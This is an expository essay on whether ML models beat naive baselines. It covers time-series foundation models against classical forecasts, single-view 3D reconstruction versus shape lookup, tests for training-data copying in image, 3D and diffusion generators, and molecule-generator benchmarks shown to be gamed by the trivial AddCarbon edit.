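A model cannot have memorized test values from after its training data ends, but it may still be familiar with the domain because it trained on many series of the same kind, perhaps including earlier years of the same series. Wikipedia traffic is the clearest case. *A decoder-only foundation model for time-series forecasting*, the research paper on the first TimesFM, describes the model's real-world training data as mostly web searches and Wikipedia page visits. The pretrained models made their largest gain on weekly Wikipedia page views, where TimesFM-3's error was 28% below that of the best classical method.

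Moghadasi and Ghaderi first measured how seasonal and how irregular each group of series was, but neither property explained the pattern of gains. The Wikipedia series had almost no measurable seasonality and the largest gains. Exchange rates were just as irregular as the Wikipedia series but showed no gain.

All six pretrained models forecast the same series, so differences between them could not come from some models getting easier series. On average, the TimesFM models ranked 0.53 places ahead of the Chronos models on Wikipedia series, but only 0.09 places ahead on other series. With 2,254 series, chance is an unlikely explanation, but the effect is small. If you picked one Wikipedia series and one other series at random, TimesFM's advantage would be larger on the Wikipedia series just over 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the domain made no difference.

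On weekly Wikipedia page views, Chronos-2's error was 26% below that of the best classical method, compared with 28% for TimesFM-3. On monthly page views, Chronos-2 was slightly ahead of TimesFM-3. Most of the gain was therefore common to the pretrained models and can't be due to something special about TimesFM's training data. But Chronos and Moirai may have trained on page views too, in which case familiarity with the data could account for more of the gain than the comparison between model families can detect.

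The weekly result also has a simpler partial explanation. Moghadasi and Ghaderi ran the classical methods on weekly data without a yearly cycle, because a search for the best ARIMA model with a 52-week season ran out of memory. This made seasonal naive identical to persistence. A pretrained model with more than a year of context could pick up the change in traffic after the holidays, which the classical methods could not represent. Repeating the value from the same week of the previous year would have tested this explanation and taken almost no compute.

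A model's familiarity with its training data helps users whose own data are similar. Forecasting page views for 2026 after training on page views up to 2023 is a real ability, similar to what the M5 winners did with Walmart's products. But developers claim more when they say a model can forecast series unlike any it has trained on. To test that claim, evaluators need domains entirely absent from the training data, which they can identify only if developers disclose what those data contain.

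### Economic series and simulated ones

Ebrahim and colleagues tested TimesFM-3 on 101 monthly US economic series. Each method received the 240 months to December 2024 and forecast the next 18. TimesFM-3 was also released after this period, so the test again relies on Google's stated cutoffs. Automatic ARIMA had the lowest average MASE, at 0.540. A combination of three classical methods scored 0.556 and TimesFM-3 scored 0.607. TimesFM-3 did not differ significantly from the classical methods and was significantly better only than seasonal naive.

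A few large misses account for much of TimesFM-3's deficit. When the US Federal Reserve cut interest rates in 2024, for example, TimesFM-3 forecast that short-term rates would fall much further than they did. Its median error (0.426) was close to ARIMA's (0.411).

They also generated 7,200 series from nine known processes. No model could have memorized these series because they were new, but TimesFM-3 had trained on other synthetic series that may have been similar. Two of the results show why the simplest baselines are still worth running.

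One process simulated sales of a slow-moving product, with zero demand about 70% of the time. TimesFM-3 had an average MASE of 0.683 to 0.780, depending on the length of the series, and beat every standard method. A forecast of zero for every period did better, at 0.668 to 0.718. MASE rewards forecasts near zero when demand is usually zero, a weakness the M5 organizers had avoided. TimesFM-3's apparent skill came mostly from forecasting close to zero, and a shop that ordered stock based on those forecasts would keep running out.

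Another process grew quickly and then leveled off at about 200. Once the series had flattened, persistence had a MASE of 1.11 in forecasts 48 steps ahead, and automatic ARIMA had 2.51. TimesFM-3 scored 8.37 because its forecast fell to 128 on average while the series stayed near 200. TimesFM-2.5 and Chronos-2 also forecast a decline. Ebrahim and colleagues could not establish why the models did this.

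### Where the pretrained models win

Outside Wikipedia, the best evidence for the pretrained models comes from electricity grids. In *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines*, Nicolaysen (2026) forecast carbon intensity, the emissions per kilowatt-hour of electricity, for nine zones in Norway and Sweden. He fixed the analysis before running the pretrained models and did not change the published code for the two existing baselines, a seasonal ARIMA model and a gradient-boosting model. The pretrained models were Chronos-2 and two sizes of Timestral, which Mistral AI released on 15 October 2026.

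On forecasts from 361 days in 2025, the three pretrained models had average errors of 6.2% to 6.4%, compared with 7.6% for seasonal ARIMA and 7.3% for gradient boosting. Each pretrained model beat seasonal ARIMA in all nine zones. Repeating the values from the same hours of the previous week gave an error of about 9.1%, so the better Timestral model had a skill of about 0.32 against that forecast. Nicolaysen did not test a forecast that repeated the latest day or the latest value.

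Chronos-2 was released late in 2025 and Timestral after the year had ended, so both could have been trained on data from that year. Mistral has not disclosed Timestral's training data. Nicolaysen therefore ran a second test on forecasts from the 14 days starting on 16 October 2026. The pretrained models were ahead again, by 0.7 to 1.3 percentage points. He had calculated beforehand that 14 days was too short to reliably detect a difference smaller than about 3 points, so he reported all six comparisons as "not determined".

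That label is cautious. Four of the six differences were statistically significant by the usual standard, and they were about as large as in 2025, whereas a lead that came from memorized data would be expected to shrink. But each forecast ran four days ahead and overlapped the next, so the 14 days contain only about four separate periods. One of the nine zones also could not separate most of the methods, because its carbon intensity stayed at exactly 24 grams throughout. Every tested method except gradient boosting was perfect there, and persistence would have been too.

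Pretrained models also do well when a series is too short for a classical method to fit. Ebrahim and colleagues took 1,000 monthly series from M4 and cut each history to the last 24 months, or two yearly cycles. TimesFM-3 had a MASE of 1.046, compared with 1.096 for the best classical combination, 1.175 for automatic ARIMA and 1.306 for seasonal naive. With the full history, TimesFM-3 and the combination tied at 0.929. M4 has been public since 2018, so contamination could have helped TimesFM-3, but the simulated series show the same weakness in automatic classical methods. With 24 observations from a seasonal process that exponential smoothing is designed for, automatic exponential smoothing scored 3.03, TimesFM-3 scored 1.15 and seasonal naive scored 1.14. Seasonal naive did well because it had the correct cycle length and nothing to estimate.

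Consistency is another argument for TimesFM-3. Across 36 combinations of process and series length, its average error over 12 steps was never more than 1.31 times that of the best method. Automatic ARIMA's worst ratio was 2.22, and the other classical methods did worse. The four other pretrained models in the study had worst ratios between 2.18 and 3.06, so this consistency was not a general benefit of pretraining. TimesFM-3's advantage over ARIMA also depended on the baseline. In a version of the test with more varied series, where the classical methods had to detect the seasonal cycle themselves, the worst ratios were 1.55 for TimesFM-3 and 1.58 for ARIMA. ARIMA's ratio fell because seasonal naive was no longer given the cycle length, which made the best score easier to match in what had been ARIMA's worst case. ARIMA's own forecasts in that case had not improved.

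Pretrained models are also faster than an automatic ARIMA search, which took a median of 54 times as long per series in Moghadasi and Ghaderi's test. A company with thousands of varied series and nobody to study each one could reasonably choose a pretrained model for its speed, even where the two are equally accurate. But Theta is nearly as fast, at about 0.04 seconds per series, and it had the lowest error on electricity.

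## Reconstructing 3D shapes from one image by looking them up

Single-view 3D reconstruction means producing a 3D model of an object from one picture. The picture shows only one side, so a program must infer depth from cues such as shading and perspective, and guess the hidden side from knowledge of similar objects. By 2018 several neural networks did well on the standard benchmark, and researchers generally assumed that these networks reasoned about 3D structure.

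In *What Do Single-view 3D Reconstruction Networks Learn?* (2019), Tatarchenko, Richter and colleagues tested a rival explanation, that a network might simply recognize the kind of object in the picture and output a typical shape of that kind. They called this recognition and placed it at the opposite end of a spectrum from reconstruction. A program that only recognizes can produce a convincing motorcycle from a picture of one, but it will fail on an object unlike any in its training data.

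### Two programs that could only recognize

Tatarchenko and colleagues used ShapeNet, a large collection of 3D computer models in 55 classes. They rendered each shape from five angles, trained on 70% of the shapes in each class, and tested on 20%. They tested three leading networks. AtlasNet assembles a surface from patches, OGN fills a grid of small cubes, and Matryoshka Networks combine nested depth maps.

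Their clustering baseline had four steps:

1. Sort the training shapes into 500 clusters of similar shapes.
2. Average the shapes in each cluster, keeping the cubes that enough of them fill.
3. Train an image classifier to predict the cluster from a picture.
4. For each test picture, return the average shape of the predicted cluster.

The retrieval baseline represented every training shape as 512 numbers, chosen so that similar shapes had similar numbers, and a network learned to predict those numbers from a picture. For a test picture, the program returned the training shape whose numbers were closest to the predicted ones, without changing the shape.

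Both programs use a large image network pretrained on photographs, so they are not simple in the way that persistence is. They are naive only in that they cannot output a shape they have not stored. That restriction was enough for the test, since the dispute was about whether the reconstruction networks did more than recognize.

Tatarchenko and colleagues also ran an oracle nearest neighbour, using each true test shape to find the training shape that overlapped it most.

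### What the oracle adds

The score was intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU = volume that both shapes fill ÷ volume that at least one of them fills

If two shapes each fill 100 cubes and share 60 of them, together they fill 140, and the IoU is 60/140, or 0.43. Identical shapes score 1.

The oracle scored well above every other method. Among the rest, lookup had the highest mean and median IoU and came first in 30 of the 55 classes, and clustering beat AtlasNet and OGN. For example, on one motorcycle in the paper, AtlasNet scored 0.38, OGN and clustering 0.46, Matryoshka Networks 0.47 and lookup 0.57, while the training set contained a motorcycle that would have scored 0.76.

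The lookup scored 0.57 instead of the oracle's 0.76 because it retrieved the wrong motorcycle, so a better lookup could have beaten the networks by more. The oracle's lead over the networks matters more for the original claim. Stored shapes could score higher on the test than any network did, so no network needed to build a new shape to reach its average score. If the oracle had averaged 0.3 and a network 0.5, copying whole shapes could not have explained the network's result. This check needs only the training and test shapes, so an evaluator can run it before training anything.

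The oracle sets an upper limit only for lookups that copy whole shapes. *Fostering Generalization in Single-view 3D Reconstruction* (2021) describes a lookup that matches small patches of the object's visible surface to patches in the training set and assembles the corresponding 3D pieces, so it can produce objects that are not in the training set. The results were roughly right, but the search took three hours per shape, while the paper's network took about four seconds.

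### Comparing the distributions of scores

Two methods can have the same mean score but perform differently on individual shapes. For example, one might score 0.5 on every shape, while the other scores 0.9 on half of them and 0.1 on the rest. Tatarchenko and colleagues therefore compared the full distributions of scores, class by class, with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. For every possible cut-off, the test compares the share of each method's scores that fall below it, and takes the largest difference. In the example, half of the second method's scores and none of the first's fall below a cut-off of 0.2, a difference of 50 percentage points. The p-value is the probability of getting a largest difference at least as big as the one observed if both sets of scores came from the same distribution.

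For the vast majority of classes, comparing a network with a recognition baseline gave a p-value above 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance. The abstract concludes that the networks are "statistically indistinguishable" from the baselines and that the state of the art performs image classification. The main text makes the weaker claim that the networks rely primarily on recognition and show limited reconstruction abilities.

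The careful version is better because failing to find a difference is weak evidence of a shared mechanism. A small sample can hide a real difference. Two methods can also have identical distributions while succeeding on different objects, for example if a network does well on armchairs and lookup does equally well on stools. A more direct test would have been to check whether both methods fail on the same pictures, or whether a network's output is closer to a stored shape than to the true one.

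*What Do Single-view 3D Reconstruction Networks Learn?* also appears to run its statistical test incorrectly. It first sorts the scores into 50 bins. The p-values in its appendix take only about 14 different values across all 55 classes, including 0.36, 0.51 and 0.68. The test gives those values for two samples of 50 points each, so the software probably treated the 50 bin counts as the data. Such a test compares the heights of the bars in two histograms and ignores their positions. Two methods with bars of height 2, 9, 5, 0 and 0, 2, 9, 5 would count as identical, even though the second scored higher. The claim that the methods are indistinguishable is therefore the weakest part of the paper, but the results for lookup and the oracle don't depend on it.

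### Why the benchmark rewarded recognition

Tatarchenko and colleagues traced the problem to the benchmark. ShapeNet aligns all objects of a class, so that every car faces the same way, and the networks had to output shapes in that standard pose whatever the angle of the picture. This makes it easy to identify the class and output a typical shape. They recommended a viewer-centered test, in which the output has to match the camera's angle. When they switched to it, OGN and Matryoshka Networks performed slightly worse and lookup much worse. The new test was harder for lookup, however, because each view of an object now counted as a separate shape to retrieve.

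IoU was also too lenient a measure. Two cars with an IoU of 0.59 can look clearly different, partly because IoU gives more weight to a solid object's interior than to its surface. Half of the lookup baseline's predictions scored below 0.43, so even the winning method usually got the shape wrong.

They proposed the F-score instead. It combines precision, the share of points on the predicted surface that lie close to the true surface, with recall, the share of points on the true surface that lie close to the predicted one. "Close" means within 1% of the width of the reconstructed volume. The table gives viewer-centered F-scores for four classes.

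| Class | AtlasNet | OGN | Matryoshka | Lookup | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Car | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Chair | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Table | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.34 |

At least one network beats lookup in each of these classes, so the paper's main result depends on the pose and the metric. On chairs, two networks even beat the oracle. They may still have only copied stored shapes. The paper defines the oracle as the stored shape with the highest IoU, so it is an upper limit only on IoU, and another stored chair may have had a higher F-score.

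The F-score also needed a correction. *3D Reconstruction of Novel Object Shapes from Single Images* (Thai, Stojanov et al., 2020) found that two identical shapes score only about 0.8 on average with the recommended 10,000 sample points, because the random points on the two surfaces don't coincide. With 100,000 points, the problem is negligible.

The last cause was that a typical test shape had a very similar shape in the training set, which is why the oracle did so well. Tatarchenko and colleagues called the train-test split contaminated and left the problem to later work.

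### Unfamiliar classes and varied training data

Thai and colleagues studied that problem by training a network on 13 ShapeNet classes and testing it on about 12,000 shapes from the other 42. When the network learned to output shapes in the standard pose, its F-score was 0.51 on new objects from familiar classes and 0.33 on unfamiliar classes. With viewer-centered training that also tilted the camera, the scores were 0.53 and 0.52. The gap almost disappeared, as one would expect if the network had stopped relying on the class.

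But in both cases, the network received the true depth and orientation of the visible surface. On a harder test with tilted views, the viewer-centered network scored 0.51 on both groups when given this information, but 0.29 and 0.26 when it had to estimate depth and orientation from the picture. An unfamiliar class may also contain familiar shapes, since ShapeNet has separate classes for telephones and cellular phones. An oracle lookup on the 42 classes would show how often that matters.

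In *A Dataset-Dispersion Perspective on Reconstruction Versus Recognition in Single-View 3D Reconstruction Networks*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2021) asked what pushes a network towards reconstruction or recognition. They sorted shapes into clusters and measured the average distance from each shape to the center of its cluster. A network that returned only the 500 average shapes of the clustering baseline would score zero with 500 clusters, because each output would be a cluster center.

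They first trained 16 networks on shapes between a cube and a sphere. When the training shapes stayed clustered and the pictures became more varied, the networks' outputs bunched together. When the shapes became more varied, the outputs spread out. On ShapeNet, switching from the standard pose to viewer-centered shapes raised one version of AtlasNet from 2.83 to 3.60 on this measure, compared with 5.68 for the true shapes, and also made its reconstructions more accurate. A wider range of camera angles in the training pictures also improved accuracy but made the outputs more clustered, a shift towards recognition that could not be detected from accuracy alone.

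Zhou and colleagues conclude that the spread of the training data is a leading factor, and acknowledge that the distinction between recognition and reconstruction has no rigorous definition. Their measure also misses some kinds of recognition. The retrieval baseline, for example, only looks shapes up, but the shapes it returns are real and varied, so its outputs could be almost as spread out as the true ones.

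### Whether current 3D generators copy

Many newer systems generate 3D shapes from a text prompt, a class label or no prompt at all. Their output has no single correct answer to be scored against, and the concern becomes whether it copies a training shape. *Memorization in 3D Shape Generation* (Pu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) measured how far each of 100 generated shapes, and each of 100 real shapes held out from the training set, was from its nearest training shape. It compared shapes by their silhouettes from ten viewpoints, a method that had matched human judgments of copying better than six other measures.

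If a generator does not copy, its shapes should be closer to the training set than the held-out shapes are about half the time. The paper reports the result as a z-score, which converts to the percentages below. Higher percentages suggest more copying.

| Generator | Tested on chairs | Tested on its whole training set |
|---|---|---|
| LAS-Diffusion, no prompt | 79% | trained only on chairs |
| LAS-Diffusion, class label | 70% | 48% |
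| Wavelet Generation | 56% | trained only on chairs |
| 3DShape2VecSet | 31% | 46% |
| Michelangelo | 12% | 51% |
| Trellis, smallest | not tested | 53% |
| Trellis, largest | not tested | 59% |

Pu and colleagues conclude that earlier models trained on small datasets copy heavily, while recent ones trained on larger datasets mostly generalize. Their visual examples support this, showing near-exact replicas from LAS-Diffusion and Wavelet Generation but new features in shapes from Michelangelo and Trellis. The percentages alone are harder to interpret, because Wavelet Generation produced replicas at 56%, while the largest Trellis model, trained on 500,000 shapes, did not appear to produce any at 59%.

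Part of the difficulty is that Pu and colleagues prompted Trellis with captions from its training data, so a good response would naturally resemble the training shape. The statistic can also give false alarms. In *The Null Is the Hard Part*, Majhi and Bagchi (2026) found that it flagged 10 of 24 image generators that copied essentially nothing. It can also miss rare copying, since three exact copies among 100 otherwise original shapes would raise the percentage by only about 1.5 points.

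Pu and colleagues also trained their own generators to see what increases copying. Copying rose with model size and fell with dataset size. Rotating training objects by random quarter turns also reduced it, which fits the 2019 diagnosis that a standard pose encourages recognition. But the effect of rotation was small. The z-score moved from −3.12 to −1.66, which with 2,500 shapes on each side is a change from about 52.5% to 51.4%.

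Developers have begun to check their own models in different ways. *MeshFlow* (2026) reports the distances from 500 generated shapes to their nearest training shapes and treats large distances as a sign of novelty, although a badly formed shape would also be far from every training shape. *PhyloSDF* (2026), a generator of animal skulls trained on 100 examples, counts a generated skull as a copy only if its distance to a training skull is less than a tenth of the smallest distance between two training skulls of the same species. None of 180 generated skulls was flagged, but the test could also miss a slightly altered copy. *Order Matters* (2025) comes closer to the 2019 question by testing a sketch-to-3D model on classes absent from its training data. Many of the results were coherent, though the model relied on familiar shapes when a sketch was sparse or ambiguous.

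Pu and colleagues tested no models that take an image as input, so the evidence that recent generators rarely copy does not settle whether models that reconstruct an object from a photograph do. *SAM 3D* (2025) introduces such a model, along with a better test set than ShapeNet, consisting of 1,000 objects that professional artists modeled from pictures. The artists' shapes are unlikely to be exact duplicates of training shapes, but an ordinary chair may still have a close match in the training data. Running an oracle nearest neighbour on the 1,000 objects would show how many have a close match, and the rest would be the right ones for comparing the model with a lookup.

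## Image and molecule generators tested for copying

A generative model produces new items that resemble its training data, such as pictures of faces or candidate drug molecules. There is no single correct output, so evaluators usually measure realism, meaning how closely a large batch of outputs resembles a large batch of real items. A program that only copies items from its training set scores very well on this measure because its outputs are real items.

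The usual realism score for images is the Fréchet inception distance, or FID. The evaluator runs generated and real images through an image-recognition network, which turns each image into a list of numbers, then compares the two sets' averages and how the numbers vary together. Random draws from the training set match it on both counts, so their FID is almost perfect. Chemists use a similar score for molecules and have tested replay as a baseline on the GuacaMol benchmark. In a results table in *Molecular generation by Fast Assembly of (Deep)SMILES fragments*, a sampler that returns training molecules unchanged scores 0.929 out of 1 for realism, higher than any listed method that generates new ones.

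Evaluators need a separate test for copying in generators, because no generator can be expected to produce more realistic outputs than a baseline that replays its training examples. This differs from 3D reconstruction, where a network could have been more accurate than a baseline that looks up a training example.

### The three-sample test

Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2020), in *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models*, designed the test that Pu and colleagues later used on 3D shapes. A generated face may be close to a training face only because faces look alike. The test therefore uses fresh photographs, which the model did not train on, to find out how close a new face would normally be. It has four steps:

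1. Collect three samples: the training set, a hold-out of fresh real items, and a batch of generated items.
2. For each fresh item and each generated item, measure the distance to the nearest training item.
3. Pair every generated item with every fresh item, and count the pairs in which the generated item is farther from the training set.
4. Divide by the total number of pairs. Without copying, the share should be about half.

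Suppose the fresh items have distances of 3, 4 and 5, and the generated items have distances of 1, 2 and 4.5. The generated items at 1 and 2 are closer than every fresh item, while the one at 4.5 is farther than the fresh items at 3 and 4. The generated item is therefore farther in 2 of the 9 pairs, or 22%, well below half.

Ranks give the same count with less work. In the combined order 1, 2, 3, 4, 4.5, 5, the generated items rank 1st, 2nd and 5th, which adds up to 8. The lowest possible total for three items is 6, so the count is 8 − 6 = 2. Since only the order matters, one very distant item cannot dominate the result.

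A z-score shows whether the count is lower than chance would produce:

z = (U − mn/2) ÷ √(mn(m + n + 1)/12)

U is the number of pairs in which the generated item is farther from the training data, m is the number of generated items and n is the number of fresh ones. A strongly negative score indicates copying. A strongly positive score means the outputs are farther from the training data than real items are, which is a sign of a poor model. In the example, z is only −1.1, and U would be 2 or lower by chance one time in five. With 200 items in each sample, the same 22% of pairs would give a z-score of −9.6, which would almost never occur by chance.

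A model can copy in one part of the data and perform badly in another, and the two effects can cancel in a test of the whole dataset. Meehan and colleagues therefore sort the data into regions of similar items and run the test within each region. One model of handwritten digits had a z-score of −8.54 in one region and +3.30 in another. Their summary score is less informative than the regional z-scores because it averages them, weighted by each region's share of the fresh items, so effects can still cancel. For example, one region at −10 and nine equally large regions at +1.1 would average −0.01.

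Meehan and colleagues also checked whether existing tests could detect copying. They used points arranged in two crescents and a generator that places a small bell curve on each training point and draws from it. When the curves are very narrow, the generator reproduces the training points. FID and two other common tests gave practically the same results for these curves as for curves of the best width. A fourth test, which checks whether each item's nearest neighbor is real or generated, showed a slight difference. It failed on handwritten digits because it needs equal numbers of training and generated images, so the researchers had to cut the training set to 10,000. This removed most of the images that had been copied, and the generators that copied most got the best scores.

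On the crescents, the three-sample score was near zero at the best width and fell sharply for narrower curves. On the digits, it also fell for narrower curves, but it wrongly indicated slight copying at the best width.

They then tested BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time, on three kinds of picture: coffee, soap bubbles and schooners. BigGAN has a setting that trades variety for quality by discarding unusual random inputs. The score stayed well below zero until that setting allowed nearly maximum variety, and Meehan and colleagues interpreted the low scores as copying. But the evidence is thin. They had only 50 fresh images of each kind, enough for three regions, and the two regions they display as copied have z-scores of −1.46 and −1.00, within the range of chance. Restricting variety could also lower the score without any copying. Typical pictures of coffee have many close neighbors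 in the training set, so a generator that makes only typical pictures will be closer to the training set than fresh photographs are. Majhi and Bagchi found similar false alarms on generators that copied essentially nothing.

### Copies that the test misses

Two of the test's inventors later showed that it can miss blatant copying. In *Data-Copying in Generative Models*, Bhattacharjee, Dasgupta and Chaudhuri (2023) built a generator for the two crescents, trained on 2,000 points, that mixes copies with poor imitations. In the most extreme version, 40% of its output was near-exact copies of 20 of those points, and the other 60% was real points with a lot of noise added.

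Noisy points can hide copies in the average. Suppose 40% of generated items are copies, which are always closer to the training set than fresh items are, and the other 60% are noisy points, which are farther in five of every six comparisons. Generated items are then farther in 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 5/6 = 0.5 of all pairs, the share expected without copying.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues replaced the comparison of averages with a definition that applies to one training example at a time. A generated item counts as a copy of a training example if both lie in a small region, centered on the training example, that meets two conditions:

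- The generator produces items in the region at least λ times as often as real items occur there.
- Real items occur there with a probability of at most γ, which keeps the region small.

They set λ to 20 and γ to 0.00025, or one real item in 4,000. In the version with 40% copies, 2% of the output falls close to each of the 20 copied points. If one real point in 10,000 falls that close to a copied point, the generator produces points there 200 times too often, and all of them count as copies. The copy rate is the share of all generated items that count as copies, so it is 40% here, and the noisy points cannot offset it.

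The table shows which tests reported significant copying. For the 2020 test, the researchers used the most suspicious region instead of the average.

| Test | No copies | 10% copies | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local definition (2023) | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2020 test, 1 region | no | no | no | no | no |
| 2020 test, 5 or 10 regions | no | no | no | no | yes |
| 2020 test, 20 regions | no | no | no | yes | yes |

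The local method does not need a fresh sample, but it has to estimate how often real items fall in very small regions. With 2,000 training points, a region that holds one real item in 4,000 contains half a point on average, which is too few to estimate the frequency by counting. The method instead counts the points in a larger region around the same center and scales down. In two dimensions, a circle with a tenth of the radius should hold about a hundredth of the points. This works only if the data are spread smoothly at small scales. Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved that without a limit on how uneven the data are, no method can guarantee an accurate estimate from a fixed amount of data.

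The experiment used two-dimensional points, and images are much harder. The method needs a number of generated items that grows with the square of the training set's size, which is impractical for millions of images. Both the 2020 test and the 2023 method also depend on how distance is measured. A generator that put a color filter on its training pictures would be copying by any ordinary standard, but its outputs would be far from the originals in pixel distance.

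### When diffusion models copy

Most current image generators are diffusion models, which are neural networks trained to recover images from noisy versions of them. To make a new image, the network starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. A network that had learned its training task perfectly would always end up with one of its training images, so researchers need to explain why diffusion models so often produce new ones.

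Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, found that whether a diffusion model copies its training images depends in large part on when training stops. They trained networks on between 128 and 32,768 photographs of celebrities' faces, reduced to 32 by 32 gray pixels. At intervals during training, they generated 10,000 images and measured the FID and the share of copies. They counted an image as a copy if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest. This rule is simple and needs no fresh sample, but it misses copies of any picture that appears twice in the training set, because the nearest and second-nearest images are then equally close.

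For a network with 4 million parameters, image quality stopped improving after about 100,000 training steps, however many photographs it trained on. Copying began after about 300 steps for each photograph in the training set, so copies would appear after about 300,000 steps with 1,000 photographs and about 3 million steps with 10,000. Stopping after image quality levels off but before copying begins gives good images without copies. By the same estimate, with fewer than about 330 photographs, copying would begin before image quality levels off.

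Copying began later for larger training sets even when Bonnaire and colleagues used the whole set at every step, so that after any given number of steps every network had seen each of its images equally often. This ruled out the explanation that networks copy small sets sooner because they see each image more often. Larger networks learned to make good images and began to copy sooner, both by the same factor, so the training set size needed to avoid copying hardly changed across the tested range of 1 to 16 million parameters.

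Bonnaire and colleagues explain the delay by the order in which networks learn. A network has to learn a smooth part, which is nearly the same for any large sample of faces, and sharp detail around each training image. Neural networks tend to learn smooth patterns first. To check the idea mathematically, the researchers analyzed a much simpler network whose first layer is random and fixed. Its training equations separate into independent directions, each with its own learning speed, and the speeds fall into two groups. The fast group captures the general pattern at a speed that does not depend on the number of training examples. The slow group fits the individual examples, and the time it needs grows in proportion to their number.

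Copying should never begin if the training set is too large for the network's parameters to store the detail. With 32,768 photographs, the network's error on new images stayed close to its error on the training images even after 11 million training steps. With smaller sets, the two errors diverged some time before the first copies appeared, so tracking the error on held-out images gives developers an early warning.

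These experiments used small grayscale images and a basic training method. With Adam, a faster method that most developers use, the same two stages appeared on synthetic data after far fewer steps, so the step counts don't carry over to commercial systems. A generator that avoids copying on average may still copy some pictures. Bonnaire and colleagues cite earlier work in which the image generators Stable Diffusion and DALL·E reproduced a non-negligible portion of their training data.

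Another way to test for copying is to train two models on separate data and compare their outputs. Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, did this with two sets of 30,000 faces that had no picture in common. Given the same starting noise, the two models produced similar faces, which were closer to each other than to the nearest training image. If the models had been copying, each would have returned a face from its own set, and the two faces would usually have differed. The result held across two network designs.

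The agreement rules out copying as the main explanation, but it is only weak evidence that both models learned what faces look like in some deeper sense, because a simple baseline also produces it. Wang and colleagues tested a linear formula that uses only the average training image and how strongly each pair of pixels varies together. From the same noise, the formula gave nearly identical images for the two sets, and these looked similar to the networks' images. Two large samples of faces have almost the same averages and correlations, so any method that relies on those will give consistent results. When the researchers split the data so that these statistics differed, the networks agreed much less.

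The baseline explains only part of the networks' behavior. Images closer to the formula's prediction tended to be more consistent, but the correlation was 0.24, so closeness to the formula accounts for about 6% of the variation in consistency across images. The networks also learn finer structure that the formula can't represent.

### AddCarbon and exact-match novelty

Chemists who generate molecules have long reported a novelty score, which might seem to solve the copying problem. Brown, Fiscato and colleagues (2018), in *GuacaMol*, included one in their benchmark for drug design, along with four other scores that run from 0 to 1. *SmileyLlama*, a paper on adapting a language model to chemistry, gives the definitions:

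- **Validity** is the share of outputs that chemistry software can read as molecules.
- **Uniqueness** is the share of valid outputs that remain after removing repeats.
- **Novelty** is the share of unique outputs that are not in the training set.
- **The KL score** measures how well the outputs match the training set on a range of physical and chemical properties.
- **The FCD score** is the equivalent of FID, and uses a network trained on molecules.

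In *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*, Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues showed that a generator can score well on novelty by making trivial changes to its training data. Their program, AddCarbon, inserts one carbon atom into a random training molecule, written in a text notation called SMILES. For example, inserting a C at the start of CCO (ethanol) gives CCCO (propanol). If the result is a valid molecule and is not in the training set, AddCarbon returns it as new.

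The table compares AddCarbon with GuacaMol's original baselines, using scores from *An Empirical Critique of Molecular Generation Evaluation*, a summary of the study.

| Method | Novelty | KL score | FCD score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random training molecules | 0.000 | 0.998 | 0.929 |
| LSTM (writes SMILES one character at a time) | 0.912 | 0.991 | 0.913 |
| AddCarbon | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.871 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.974 | 0.982 | 0.863 |
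| Adversarial autoencoder | 0.998 | 0.886 | 0.529 |
| Graph MCTS (tree search) | 0.994 | 0.522 | 0.015 |
| ORGAN (generative adversarial network) | 0.687 | 0.267 | 0.000 |

AddCarbon also scored 1.000 for validity and 0.999 for uniqueness. Its novelty score is always perfect because it discards any molecule already in the training set. Its KL and FCD scores are high because one extra carbon atom barely changes the properties of a typical drug-like molecule. Of the methods that generate new molecules, only the LSTM had a better FCD score. The gap between them looks small because GuacaMol calculates the score as exp(−0.2 × distance). The scores correspond to distances from the training set of about 0.46 for the LSTM and 0.69 for AddCarbon, compared with 0.74 for the variational autoencoder.

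The result shows that these five scores can't distinguish a method that has learned to design molecules from one that makes trivial edits, but it doesn't show that the other methods copy. An exact-match test detects only exact copies, which are the easiest kind to avoid.

Researchers still report the same scores eight years after GuacaMol. *Higher-Order Molecular Grammars for Generative and Foundation Models in Chemistry* (2026) lists nine models with FCD scores from 0.399 to 0.844 and KL scores from 0.880 to 0.977. AddCarbon scored higher than all nine on both measures, with 0.871 for FCD and 0.982 for KL. The scores come from separate runs, and the settings may differ slightly, since real training molecules scored 0.961 for FCD in the newer table and 0.929 in the older one. This suggests that the newer settings are more lenient, in which case AddCarbon would probably score even higher under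 them.

A graded measure of novelty is harder to satisfy. *Prospective de novo drug design with deep interactome learning* compares each generated molecule with the most similar training molecule and calculates the share of structural features that the two don't have in common. If they have 25 distinct features between them and share 20, the novelty is 1 − 20/25 = 0.2. The paper also compares scaffolds, the rings and links that remain after removing side groups. Adding a carbon atom to a side group leaves the scaffold unchanged, so the new molecule would have no scaffold novelty.

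Even a graded score needs a baseline, because chemists often make many variants of one promising molecule, and fresh real molecules may therefore also be very similar to training molecules. The three-sample test provides one by measuring how close the fresh molecules are to the training set. For models that assign probabilities to molecules, Renz and colleagues recommend checking the probability of held-out molecules, because a model that mostly memorizes will assign little probability to real molecules outside its training set.

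They also used a hold-out to study generators that search for molecules with a high predicted effect on a disease-related protein. For each of three proteins, they split the known active and inactive molecules in half. A classifier trained on one half guided the generator, and a classifier trained on the other half served as a control. With all three generators, the guiding score rose faster than the control score, which sometimes stalled or fell. The generated molecules also ended up closer to the half used to train the guiding classifier. If a generator had found what makes a molecule active, its molecules should have been about equally close to both halves.

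### Simple baselines for inventing crystals

Making small edits to known materials proved a strong method for generating crystals, because researchers can judge a new crystal by more than its resemblance to old ones. They estimate its energy with a physics calculation called density functional theory, and count the crystal as stable if no combination of competing materials has lower energy. Laboratories have the best chance of making crystals that are stable.

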